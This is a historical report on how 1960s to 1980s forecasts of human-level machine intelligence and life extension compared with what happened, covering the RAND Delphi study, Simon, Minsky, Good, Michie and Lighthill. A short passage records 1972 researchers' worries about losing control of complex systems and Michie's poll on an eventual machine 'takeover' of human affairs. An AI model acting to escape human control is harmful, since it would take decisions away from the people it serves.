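# Forecasts of machine intelligence and immortality from the 1970s and 1980s, and how their dates fared

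## What was being forecast, and what the 1970s inherited

In the 1970s and 1980s, computer scientists, gerontologists (scientists who study ageing), futurists and journalists published predictions of when machines would think as well as people do and when ageing would no longer cut human lives short. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation whose work was then mostly military, had already published expert panels' forecasts for both in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964). One panel thought it as likely as not that by 1990 a machine would score above 150 on a standard IQ test. Another forecast when a chemical treatment for ageing would add 50 years to human life, and its middle estimate lay somewhere between 2020 and 2100.

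### Events, dates and confidence

Readers can check a forecast only if it names an event and a date. A stated confidence also helps, because one miss does not refute a forecaster who gave even odds. The IQ forecast gave a test score, the year 1990 and a fifty-fifty chance. A dated forecast is a published statement that an event will happen by, around or not before a stated year, and its horizon is the number of years from when the forecast was made to that year. The IQ forecast had a horizon of 26 years.

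Plenty of confident writing from the period fails this test. *Learning From the Past*, a post on the longevity research website Fight Aging!, quotes a popular work of the 1970s whose author reported that "sober and cautious" scientists thought human lifespan could double or triple. The claim gives no year and concerns what is possible, so nothing that has happened since can disprove it.

Forecasts of machine intelligence are usually weakest in how they define the event. Human-level machine intelligence means a machine able to do the intellectual work an adult human can do, but the early forecasters rarely put it that way. Some wrote of any work a man can do, others of most "compartments of intellect", and RAND's panel of a test score. These are different events, because a machine could do brilliantly on an IQ test and be useless at running an office. This report therefore has to give each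 forecast in its author's own words.

In forecasts about ageing, two measures are easily confused. Life expectancy is the average number of years people of a given age would live at current death rates. Maximum lifespan is the greatest age on record for any member of a species. If ten people die at 1, 1, 2, 50, 60, 65, 70, 75, 80 and 96, their average age at death is 50. If clean water and vaccines save the three youngest, who instead die at 68, 70 and 76, the average rises to 71, but the oldest person still dies at 96.

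Something close to this happened in the twentieth century. Denham Harman, in *A Major National Program Is Needed To Solve The Mysteries Of Aging*, gave life expectancy at birth as 47.9 years in 1900, 69.2 in the mid-1950s and 74.9 in 1989. It rose by nearly five months a year over the first period and about two months a year over the second. The demographer S. Jay Olshansky gave the main reason for the slowdown in an interview, *Longevity, Aging, and Life Expectancy*. Most of the early gain came from saving the young, which a society can do only once. Later gains must come from older people, and ageing itself limits those gains.

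Life extension means lengthening life by slowing or repairing ageing, not by preventing early deaths. Immortality, in the forecasts of the period, means life with no limit set by ageing or disease, though people could still die in accidents. Even careful forecasters mixed up the measures of how long people live. Gordon and Helmer listed their ageing item as an extension of "life span", asked the panel about "average life span" in the last round, and changed it to a life expectancy of over 100 years in their summary for the year 2100.

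### Simon and Minsky

The forecasts of machine intelligence that the 1970s inherited came mostly from Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two founders of artificial intelligence research. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, went back to the original texts, and some of the famous lines read differently in context.

In a 1957 talk Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, and that a computer would write music to which critics would grant considerable aesthetic value. The chess prediction failed, because no computer beat a reigning world champion in a match until 1997. The music prediction is harder to score, because Simon did not say which critics or how many. His largest claim was that in "a visible future" machines would handle the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds, but he gave no year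 for it.

In his best-known line, from 1960, he wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The line comes from a passage about jobs, in which Simon argued that comparative advantage, an idea from the economics of trade, would decide which work went to machines and which to people. Read without that context, it is a forecast of human-level machine intelligence, and more, by 1980. Suppose a machine keeps accounts a hundred times as fast as a clerk and clears a building site twice as fast as a labourer. Although it is better at both, an employer with only a few machines gets the most from them by using them for the accounts and leaving the site to people. Simon expected people to keep their advantage in work on rough ground, in some kinds of problem-solving that nobody had reduced to a routine, and in services that need face-to-face human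 contact. He thought they would do somewhat less of an organisation's daily work and spend more time maintaining the system that did it.

Muehlhauser takes this as a reason to doubt that Simon was forecasting human-level machine intelligence. The doubt seems only partly fair. Comparative advantage still applies when a machine beats people at everything, so the economic argument does not cancel the technical claim. The passage does rule out a 1980 in which machines have taken over all the work, which is what the line suggests when quoted alone. The technical claim failed in any case. Daniel Crevier, a historian of the field whom Muehlhauser quotes, judged that the intelligent machine seemed no closer at the end of the 1970s than it had ten years before.

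Minsky was more guarded at first. In 1961, when he was 33, he said that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He died in 2016. By 1967 he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 20 to 30 years, the date falls between 1987 and 1997. The forecast had not come true by the end of the 1990s.

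Some researchers were more cautious. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, reported in 1960 that a study group working for the US Air Force did not expect machines to do much militarily useful thinking on their own before 1980. He hoped that people and computers would work closely together for perhaps 15 years before then, and added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer from any then in use, but he gave no date. Muehlhauser found that the great majority of early publications in the field contain no forecast of how fast it would move, and he suspects that sceptics had less reason than optimists to write their views down. The British mathematician I. J. Good was among the few others who named years. The few surviving forecasts therefore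 come from people who chose to make them, and may be a poor guide to what their colleagues thought.

### How a Delphi study works

RAND's Delphi method was meant to avoid relying on a lone enthusiast and to hear from sceptics who would otherwise stay silent. In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey anonymously in rounds, see the group's answers and may revise their own. Gordon (2016), in *The Delphi Method*, traces the method to researchers at RAND, among them Helmer, Nicholas Rescher and Norman Dalkey. They thought experts were more likely to be right than other people, especially when the experts agreed, but distrusted face-to-face discussion because the loudest voice wins and people will not drop an opinion in front of their peers. An earlier RAND project studied how to combine horse-racing handicappers' published tips so that the result did better than any one handicapper.

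For the 1964 study, Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Thirty-five were RAND staff and seven were RAND consultants. The outsiders included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke and the physicist Dennis Gabor. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart.

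In the first round, the science panel named breakthroughs that the world needed and that looked feasible within 50 years. Gordon and Helmer reduced the answers to 49 items. In the second round, each expert распределed 100 percentage points across time periods for every item, according to when it might happen. Gordon and Helmer used these to calculate the year by which each expert gave the event an even chance. They then found the median of those years, with half the answers earlier and half later, and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers. In the third round, they showed the panel the prevailing opinion and asked anyone well outside it to explain why. In the fourth, the experts read the dissenters' reasons and gave their final years.

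Helmer (1967), in *Analysis of the Future*, used the IQ machine to illustrate all this. He reported that the panel's median moved to a much earlier date, ending at 1990, and that the spread of answers shrank, "presumably influenced" by convincing arguments. The 1964 report suggests that the larger move came from changing the question to a much easier one. The item originally asked about computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". Gordon and Helmer then replaced it with a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150, for which the median was 1995. In the last round they explained that "comprehends" meant only the ability to respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams, and the median moved to 1990. Argument may account for those last five years, though the clarification may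 have helped.

They acknowledged that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and that some asked for the exact date of an event that could only come gradually. One respondent complained that people who agreed on every point of technology could still give dates at opposite ends of the range because they had read the question differently. Gordon later added that one panel's answers do not predict what another panel would say. For example, the study's automation and science panels gave median dates ten years apart for a direct link between brain and computer that would extend human intelligence.

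### The 1964 dates and their outcomes

Each date below is the year by which the median expert gave the event an even chance. An upper quartile of "never" means at least a quarter of the panel did not expect the event at any date.

| Event | Panel | Median | Middle half of answers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine scores above 150 on standard IQ tests | Automation | 1990 | 1984–2000 | Missed; machines able to take such tests in plain English came in the 2020s |
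| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | Science | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Has not happened |
| Brain linked to computer, extending intelligence | Automation | 2010 | 1985–2600 | Has not happened |
| Brain linked to computer, extending intelligence | Science | 2020 | 1990–never | Has not happened |
| Chemical control of ageing, adding 50 years | Science | Between 2020 and 2100 | Given only on a chart | Has not happened |

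No machine in 1990 could read a printed IQ test in ordinary English and answer it, let alone score 150. Programs that can read such questions, including diagrams, and do well on them arrived with the large language models of the 2020s, more than 30 years after the median date. Gordon and Helmer also asked respondents by what year they felt 90% sure an event would happen, and this was typically 1.8 times as far off as the year they gave for even odds. For the IQ machine, that ratio gives about 2011, which was still too early. Brain implants now let some paralysed people move a cursor or produce speech, but they restore a lost ability, while the forecast brain link was meant to extend intelligence.

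Gordon and Helmer showed the median date for ageing only as a bar on a chart, without a figure. The chart is in date order, and ageing comes directly after the brain link, which the science panel put at 2020. They also listed ageing among the developments with a median no later than 2100. In their own comments they were bolder, writing that people expected biochemical extension of life "within a generation or two". Two generations have passed since 1964, or nearly so. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, RAND's own look back, conceded that ageing remained beyond control, and no treatment since has come close to adding 50 years. The panel's median may still be decades away, so it has not failed as the 1990 date has. However, the science panel was an odd group to ask. The breakdown of all 82 respondents by profession has lines for engineers, economists, physical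 scientists, mathematicians and writers, but none for biologists or physicians.

Gordon later judged the study as a whole more favourably. He counts organ transplants, oral contraceptives, artificial organs and automated translation among the forecasts that were "on target", and fusion power, general immunisation and a manned Mars landing among the big misses. But he gives no years for the successes, which matters for translation. He and Helmer had included automatic translating machines in their picture of 1984, and the machines arrived decades late. Two years after their report, a US advisory committee found that no machine had yet translated general scientific text and that none was likely to do so soon, and the US government cut off funding.

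The study also erred in the other direction by underestimating population growth. Its median forecast for world population in 2000 was 5.1 billion, but the true figure was over 6 billion. It put 8 billion at around 2100, though Bauman noted that the world already had 7.8 billion people in 2020. Most of the experts on that panel had thought that food production and distribution would advance too slowly, limiting the fall in death rates that medicine was bringing.

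None of this was visible in the 1960s, and the method spread fast. Time's essay *The Futurists*, about professional forecasters and their predictions for the year 2000, explained Delphi, scenario writing and computer models to a mass readership. By 1977, *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a paper from an international systems-analysis institute, reported a slight disenchantment. It argues that a forecast should be judged by whether it helps planners separate the uncertainty they could remove from the uncertainty they could not. The IQ machine forecast does badly by this standard too. In the 1964 study, the gap between the quartiles was on average about as long as the time to the forecast date. The IQ machine was forecast for 26 years ahead, so a typical gap would have been about 26 years, but it was 16. The panel agreed on this date more closely than was usual at that distance, and the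 date was wrong by more than 30 years.

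## Dates for thinking machines in the early 1970s

*Meet Shaky, the First Electronic Person* (Darrach, 1970), published in Life magazine on 20 November 1970, described Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute in California. People still quote the article for a forecast that Darrach reported hearing from Marvin Minsky, that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then start to educate itself, reach genius level within months, and have "incalculable" powers a few months later.

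Counting from publication, that puts the forecast between 1973 and 1978. The journalist Brad Darrach asked other researchers about it. Many thought it somewhat wishful, and he wrote that "give us 15 years" was a common reply, which would mean 1985. He also mentioned computer scientists, mostly hardware engineers, who dismissed talk of self-directing machines as "cybernetic hoopla". Darrach himself predicted that the chess program Mac Hack would "probably master the masters" in four or five years. If he meant beating the world champion, his prediction was more than 20 years too early.

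### Did Minsky say it?

Minsky denied saying this. Muehlhauser collected the evidence, much of it from two histories of the field. Daniel Crevier writes that Minsky vehemently denied the statement when he saw it in print and issued a letter denouncing the article. Pamela McCorduck mentions a long rebuttal. Minsky cannot have issued a denial in 1970 to escape a forecast that had already failed. In an interview published in 1997, he said that Darrach had made the quotation up.

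Bert Raphael, one of the three men Darrach named as heads of the Shakey project, cast doubt on the rest of the article. The article opens with a demonstration in which a scientist types an instruction and the robot rolls down a corridor at about four miles an hour, looking in at each open door. It finds a platform in the fourth room, pushes a ramp against it, drives up and nudges a block off the top. Raphael told McCorduck that his team was changing computer systems the whole time Darrach was there and never demonstrated anything for him. He also said many of the direct quotations were "imaginary or completely out of context".

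Darrach also made errors that are easy to check, misspelling the robot's name throughout and calling Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that Shakey, with the right equipment, could roam the moon for months without a signal from Earth and lay plank bridges over crevices. Crevier commented that it could barely manage a straight corridor. The team's own proposal was more modest. According to *1967*, a page about Shakey on the website Cyberneticzoo, the proposal's long-range goal was a machine that could gather and send back information in a hostile environment, and it named the period 1970 to 1980.

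Getting Turing's first name wrong was careless, but an invented demonstration would cast much more doubt on the quotation, and Raphael was in a position to know whether it was invented. However, he was describing a visit to Stanford, while Minsky worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and a reporter who embellished one visit could still have quoted someone accurately on another. The article itself contains a better reason for doubt. Darrach wrote that Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had just begun a two-year effort to get a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert told him it took a page of instructions to convey that Mary, who had a little lamb, did not have it for lunch. Anyone at that stage would have had to be extraordinarily hopeful to expect a machine that could read Shakespeare by 1973, or even by 1978.

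Still, Minsky was an optimist. Three years earlier he had put his name to a forecast of "within a generation", and only the date in the quotation would have been out of character. He later recalled having believed in "realism", by which he meant John McCarthy's remark that an intelligent system would take from four to four hundred years. In 1977 McCarthy, who ran the artificial intelligence laboratory at Stanford, gave a reporter a slightly different range, "five to 500 years", and explained that the work needed conceptual breakthroughs. He said it would take "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first.

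Muehlhauser could not find the remark before 1977, so he could not tell whether either man thought this way in 1970. McCarthy did by April 1972, when he wrote to Donald Michie, the head of machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, that the goal might be five hundred years away or only five. He wrote the letter within 17 months of the Life article, but it is only indirect evidence of Minsky's view. McCarthy may have come to the view late. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy had founded the Stanford project in 1963 hoping to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

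Counted from 1972, McCarthy's range runs from 1977 to 2472, so it hardly commits him to anything as a dated forecast. Its value lies in his reason for it, which was that nobody could schedule discoveries that had not yet been made.

Minsky's rebuttal might settle the matter, but in 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy. Until someone finds one, the "three to eight years" is best recorded as a forecast that Life published and Minsky disowned, and it should not count among his failed predictions.

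### I. J. Good's four dates

Over eleven years, Irving John Good, a mathematician and wartime codebreaker, published four predicted dates for machines that would think as well as people or far better.

| Published | Event | Date | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | "A really useful artificial brain" | About 1979 (1972 to 1989) | 20 years (13 to 30) |
| 1962 | A machine that sets off an explosive growth of science | 1978 | 16 years |
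| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine" | More likely than not by the end of 2000 | At most 35 years |
| 1970 | An "ultraintelligent machine" | About 1994 (1984 to 2004) | 24 years (14 to 34) |

The first date comes from Good (1959), *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture he had given at an IBM laboratory the previous December. He guessed 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years, which left more room for delay than for early success. People who quote him tend to omit his condition that the estimate applied only if someone built the machine within a century, which he thought "odds on", meaning more likely than not. If he put the chance of that at 60%, and 20 years was his median estimate given that condition, then he gave a machine by 1979 only about a 30% chance.

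He thought progress might be slow because the human cortex has an enormous number of nerve cells. But within ten years electronic parts might work a million times as fast as nerve cells, and engineers could select good designs deliberately, while evolution had been blind and wasteful. Once a machine was good enough, people could set it to designing a better one, and at that point "an 'explosion' will clearly occur".

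Three years later, Good argued in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) that the main problem was to build something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He reasoned that evolution took billions of years to produce a baby, and only the last million were spent in human form. Going from the lizard to a baby would mainly take more money, and going from a baby to "the baby Newton" only a small percentage more. His guess for "all this" was 1978, at a cost of 10^(8.7 ± 1) dollars, or about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. He introduced the guess with "for what it is worth" and conceded that machines might turn out to be merely very useful for finding information, but he thought such a limit unlikely.

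People remember Good for *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined the machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and thought it "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. The end of the century was the outer limit of his forecast, so it does not contradict 1978. Good wrote most of the paper well before it appeared. In his note on the text, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, he dates the first draft to April 1963, so his forecast looked about 37 years ahead.

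Good (1970) revised his earlier date to "c. 1994 ± 10" in *Some future social repercussions of computers*. He also sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come, and proposed an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines.

All four of Good's dates were too early. His central date moved about 15 years later between 1959 and 1970, so he expected a longer wait in 1970 than he had in 1959. This looks like a real loss of confidence in the earlier date, though a small one considering how little had happened in between. Part of the shift could come from the change of event, since an ultraintelligent machine is harder to build than a useful artificial brain. But Good argued in 1959 that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to the size at which the explosion began, so he expected the two events to come close together.

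### The Serbelloni meeting

Good's 1965 paper was among the reading Michie chose for a June 1972 conference on the social implications of machine intelligence. He had persuaded the Rockefeller Foundation to host it at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como. Powell (2023) reconstructed the conference from the archives in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*. Ten men took part, including McCarthy. Nine came from machine intelligence research or related industries, and the tenth was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie invited as a "lay assessor".

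The group's list of risks included people handing decisions over to machines, losing control of systems too complex to understand, "aids for political megalomaniacs", and cut-throat international competition in machine intelligence. They also discussed a few remedies, such as state monitoring of access to large databases. They then signed a noncommittal conclusion, in which they acknowledged that computing already had important social consequences but said that machine intelligence needed more time to develop.

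Before he arrived, McCarthy had argued for waiting. He told Michie in April that by the time people understood machine intelligence well enough to build it, they would know far more about the effects of different policies, and could ask the machine itself. But he also thought the machine might be only five years away, and that one as intelligent as a person would become much more intelligent with the next generation of computers. If both were true, people might have very little time to ask it.

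Powell argues that the group was disingenuous in claiming it was too early to speculate. Its members speculated freely, she says, but put off any limit on their own research at a time when some of them feared for their funding. Michie did face funding pressure. But McCarthy's view that it was too soon to act follows fairly naturally from his view that nobody could tell how far off the machines were. Michie was less willing to wait. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study and tried to hold another conference in 1974, 1975 and 1976, without success.

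### What 67 computer scientists expected

Michie had given the participants at Serbelloni two copies of a questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last. He then sent the same questions to a larger group, described in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973, Nature) as 67 British and American computer scientists "working in, or close to, the machine intelligence field". In one of the questions, he asked how many years it would be before there was a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level".

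Michie printed the answers only as a graph. Müller and Bostrom (2016) read the figures off it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* and labelled them as percentages. But the figures add up to 62, so they are almost certainly numbers of people.

| Answer | Calendar year | People | Running share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1977 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 years | 1982 | 1 | 2% |
| 20 years | 1992 | 17 | 29% |
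| 50 years | 2022 | 19 | 60% |
| More than 50 years | After 2022 | 25 | 100% |

Another table of the same results, which Muehlhauser used, gives slightly different shares: 27% for 20 years or less, 32% for 20 to 50 years and 42% for more than 50. Fewer than three in ten expected human-level machine intelligence by 1992. Nobody chose five years and one person chose ten, so the Life forecast had almost no support among people in the field two years after it appeared.

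The median answer was 50 years. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, converts this to 2022 but points out that someone who thought 35 years may have had to round up to 50. The median respondent's estimate could therefore lie anywhere between 1992 and 2022. If the estimates of those who ticked 50 years were spread evenly over that range, the median would fall a little after 2010. Even 1992 is 14 years later than the last year in the Life quotation and 12 years later than Simon's 1980. The later dates in the range are far closer to the capable machines of the 2020s.

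The poll has several weaknesses as a measure of opinion. Michie did not define adult human level or ask how confident people were. Someone who expected the machine in 60 years ticked the same box as someone who expected it in 600. He did not say how he chose the 67 people or how many others he had asked. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says the article does not make clear whether he ran the poll himself, a doubt that Powell's archive work removes. Michie wrote that an objective basis for forecasting was "lacking at present", so he could only record samples of opinion.

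Michie's survey is still better evidence of what researchers expected than the famous quotations. Grace counted 63 respondents, and only eleven other forecasts from before 1980 in the collection she was using. She notes that public statements tend to be more optimistic, whereas Michie's respondents answered because he asked them. Michie also asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

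Michie's article helps explain why the field had become cautious. The computer on board the Apollo spacecraft could guide a crew to the Moon and back, he wrote, because its programmers had supplied a routine for every probable situation. A trip to the tobacconist's and back was much harder, because the stairs might be blocked, the front door locked or the weather wet, and no programmer could list everything that might happen. Michie thought primitive working models able to cope with such things were "not very far off", but he left open how long it would take to get from there to near-human performance.

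### Dreyfus and Lighthill against near dates

Some critics thought even long dates assumed too much. In a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky bet that a computer of the day could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?"

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the fullest case, first in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for RAND, and then in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He saw a pattern in which a program did something impressive on a simple task, its makers announced the first step towards general intelligence, and progress then stalled. He compared this to a man climbing a tree and claiming to have made progress towards reaching the moon. Dreyfus argued that a good chess player sees at once which part of the board matters, without working through the alternatives, and that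 a listener picks the right meaning of an ambiguous sentence from the situation. He thought people do not do these things by following explicit rules, so adding more rules to a program would not bring it closer to doing them.

If Dreyfus was right, the published dates were worse than too early, because they assumed methods that would not lead to a thinking machine. Historians disagree about how good his argument was. McCorduck's account left Muehlhauser with the impression that Dreyfus argued badly and knew little about the field, while Crevier thought Dreyfus was right on many points. After reading the 1965 report himself, Muehlhauser sided with Crevier, though he admitted that he could not know how it would have struck him without hindsight. He also noticed that Dreyfus was careless with his terms, often writing that a "digital computer" could not do something when he meant a digital computer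 programmed with the methods of the time. Today's language models run on digital computers but learn from examples instead of depending on hand-written rules, so they refute the claim about digital computers in general but not the one about those earlier methods.

James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, reached a similar verdict after the head of Britain's Science Research Council asked him to survey the field to help the council decide what to fund. Lighthill submitted his report in 1972, and the council published it in 1973. He wrote that respected scientists had told him to expect an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and machines cleverer than people by 2000. He compared these hopes with researchers' earlier promises, which they had not kept.

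His main technical explanation was the combinatorial explosion. When a program works by trying out possibilities, the number it has to try multiplies with every step. With ten choices at each step, there are 1,000 possible three-step plans and 10 billion possible ten-step plans. Methods that work on a toy problem therefore fail on a real one, and faster computers help only a little.

Michie called the explosion the "natural enemy" of everyone in the field, but he thought stored knowledge could defeat it. His best example was DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of organic compounds from laboratory measurements. One compound had 11,428,365 possible structures. The program's chemical knowledge and one kind of measurement cut these to 22,366, and a second kind of measurement left a single candidate.

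But DENDRAL dealt with chemistry, which is a small, tidy subject. Michie also described a pair of sentences from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which a city council refuses some women a permit for a demonstration. In the first, the council refuses because "they" feared violence, and in the second because "they" advocated revolution. Readers know immediately that the first "they" means the councillors and the second means the women. To get this right, Michie wrote, a machine would need knowledge "reaching into almost every corner of social and political life". Nobody knew how to give a machine that knowledge. DENDRAL was good evidence that useful specialised programs were close, but it gave very little indication of when a machine would have the general intelligence of an adult.

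Lighthill sorted the field's work into practical automation, the study of the brain, and a middle category that included building robots. He approved of the first two. He thought the third was worth funding only if it connected the other two, and concluded that it had not. McCarthy replied that this classification left out the field's actual purpose, which was to study problem solving as a science in its own right. He conceded that the practical benefits so far had been peripheral, including LISP, a programming language that physicists had also taken up, and early proposals for letting several people share one computer.

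McCarthy did not defend any of the dates. Around the same time, he wrote that human-level intelligence was not near and that nobody could estimate how far off it was until someone made the missing discoveries. He and Lighthill therefore held similar views of the forecasts, but they disagreed about whether a goal with no date deserved public money. The British government sided with Lighthill and ended its support for the research at all but two universities.

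## The 1973 expert panel that dated intelligent products one by one

While McCarthy, Michie and Lighthill argued about general intelligence, four researchers in California asked the more practical question of which intelligent machines a company might sell and when each would exist. Oscar Firschein and Martin Fischler worked at the aerospace company Lockheed, and Stephen Coles and Jay Tenenbaum at the Stanford Research Institute, the home of Shakey. In August 1973 Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) presented *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* at a conference at Stanford. The following July, IEEE Spectrum (1974), a magazine for electrical engineers, published their summary, *Intelligent machines are on the way*. It gives dates for nine products, defines each and describes how far the technology had got, so its forecasts are unusually easy to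 check.

The four did not think human-level machine intelligence was close. In their 1973 abstract, they wrote that machines were "still remote" from anything comparable in complexity to human thought. As Muehlhauser points out, they also reprinted Michie's 1972 poll, in which most of the dates were distant. Yet the experts they consulted expected prototypes of all nine products within about 12 years. They evidently believed that a machine could teach, diagnose or take dictation about as well as a person without having a person's general intelligence.

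Coles also edited the newsletter of an American association of artificial intelligence researchers. Its August 1973 issue, SIGART (1973), reprinted an article from the journal Science saying that the field had outlived the "excess optimism" of its early years. Researchers told Science that the US defence research agency, which gave the field about $4.5 million a year, was getting nervous about paying for basic research. That gave researchers a reason to promise useful products, although the experts gave their dates anonymously and had little to gain personally by exaggerating.

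### How the products got their dates

The study began with 21 hypothetical products, which Firschein and his co-authors took to a workshop of local engineers. They asked the engineers to advise an invented company, International Artificial Intelligence Products, Inc., which had hired some of the best people in the field and had to choose what to make. The engineers considered whether each product was feasible, what stood in the way, how to market it and how it might affect society. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*, a blog post by the law firm Aird & Berlis, mentions self-driving cars, household robots, computer psychiatry and computer adjudication among the 1973 paper's predictions.

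The panelists agreed that the nine products later illustrated in IEEE Spectrum were feasible and likely to be available within 15 years, by about 1988. They thought the same of four others: an automated inquiry system, a weather analysis system, a computer model of a patient's body, and a machine that would use an animal's brain and eyes to guide its mechanical parts. The magazine gives no individual dates for these four or for the remaining eight. The nine dated products are therefore ones that looked near, and selecting products this way tends to favor those whose difficulty people have underestimated.

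In a three-round Delphi study, Firschein and his co-authors asked 41 artificial intelligence experts when each product would exist as a prototype and when it would be on sale. The magazine printed only the prototype dates and didn't show how widely the answers varied.

The four admitted that answering all three rounds took about five hours and that most experts had little time to spare. They also said that some experts disliked parts of the questionnaire but did not think correcting them was worth the effort, so they answered half-heartedly. This weakens any agreement the panel reached, because the results don't distinguish experts who accepted the group's date from those who didn't bother to dispute it.

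The panel members also rated their own expertise, so that the best-informed answers could count for more. But true experts tended to be modest and novices to inflate their ratings, so most people ended up in the "moderately expert" range, which gave the novices' dates too much weight and the experts' too little. The four tried to correct for this with a calibration technique from the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation, but doubted that the problem had any valid solution.

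### The nine dates and their outcomes

In the calculations below, "late 1970s" means 1978, "early 1980s" means 1982 and "mid-1980s" means 1985. A prototype counts if it met the definition, even if it was never used outside a laboratory. Few of these products have an agreed first example, so the outcome dates are approximate. "Disputed" marks cases where a reasonable reader could choose a very different date or say that nothing yet fits.

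| Product | Expected prototype | First prototype to fit | Error | Practical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification | Late 1970s | About 1980, from fingerprints | About 2 years late | Police forces, early 1980s |
| Industrial robot with vision | About 1980 | About 1980, one task at a time (disputed) | Close to zero | Factories, early 1980s |
| Voice-response order taker | About 1980 | About 1992 | About 12 years late | Telephone services, late 1990s |
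| Talking typewriter | Mid-1980s | About 2016 (disputed) | About 31 years late | Less accurate dictation software, 1997 |
| Universal game player | By 1980 | 2017 (disputed) | About 37 years late | Little commercial use |
| Robot tutor | Early 1980s | About 2023 (disputed) | About 41 years late | From 2023 |
| Automated intelligence system | Early 1980s | About 2024 (disputed) | About 42 years late | From about 2025 |
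| Automatic diagnostician | About 1980 | About 2024 (disputed) | About 44 years late | Single diseases, from 2018 |
| Computer-controlled artificial organs | Mid-1980s | None for the full range; a heart in 1982 | At least 41 years late | Hearts, mainly for patients awaiting transplants |

The forecasts looked only 5 to 12 years ahead, but their median error is 37 years. By the workshop's deadline of about 1988, only the identification system and the industrial robot met their definitions.

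A more generous reader could score the forecasts much higher by setting aside the performance standards in the definitions. The typewriter had to make as few errors as a human typist, and the tutor had to come near the level of a human teacher. Without those conditions, the panel would have been predicting dates for products that were almost on sale already. Limited order takers existed in 1974, as did interactive programs that took in symptoms and test results and returned a diagnosis, and the best computer tutors of the time let students ask unanticipated questions about the subject. Aird & Berlis conclude that everything on the 1973 list now exists "to one extent or another", but someone could have written the same about half of the nine products by 1985.

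Some entries set an easier test for the prototype than for the finished product. The industrial robot was supposed to inspect and assemble goods in a wide variety of factories, but its prototype date of about 1980 is for "robots with eye–hand coordination skills", which laboratories already had. SIGART describes Freddy, a robot at Edinburgh with a mechanical hand and two television cameras. After people had taught it to recognise the parts of a toy, it picked the pieces it needed out of a heap and built the toy unaided in about an hour and a half. Carmakers and other manufacturers began using robots with cameras in the early 1980s, usually after engineers had set each one up for a particular job. The prototype date was about right, or even late, but robots that could work in a wide variety of factories were much further off.

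The identification forecast did well partly because a system could meet it by recognising voices, fingerprints or faces. In 1974 it was hard to build a system that could tell apart more than 50 to 100 people by any of the three. Japan's police had a large automated fingerprint system in the early 1980s, and San Francisco's had one by 1984, though examiners still checked the matches by eye. If the definition had required faces, the forecast would have been decades too early, because programs could not recognise faces in ordinary photographs as well as people could until the 2010s.

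Speech took longer. An order taker of 1974 could handle about 500 items, and for a larger catalogue customers had to give code numbers. By the early 1990s, laboratory programs could answer spoken questions about airline flights without prior samples of the speaker's voice. Taking a customer's order is a similar task because it also concerns one narrow subject.

The talking typewriter had no such limit. In 1974 a machine could reliably transcribe 50 to 100 words if the speaker said them one at a time. Software that took dictation at normal speed went on sale in 1997, 12 years after the panel's date, but it made far more mistakes than a good typist. In 2016 Microsoft researchers reported matching professional transcribers on a standard set of recorded telephone conversations. IBM researchers then measured a lower human error rate, so the year in which machines matched people is open to argument.

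The game player had to play chess, checkers, Go, bridge, Scrabble and Monopoly, at levels from novice to master. The panel expected a prototype by 1980 that people could teach a new game as they would teach a human opponent. Each program of the day could play only one game, using knowledge that programmers had painstakingly worked out by examining their own play. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, given only the rules, taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi to a level above any human player. Even 2017 is a lenient date for meeting the forecast, because AlphaZero learned each game separately and did not play bridge, Scrabble or Monopoly.

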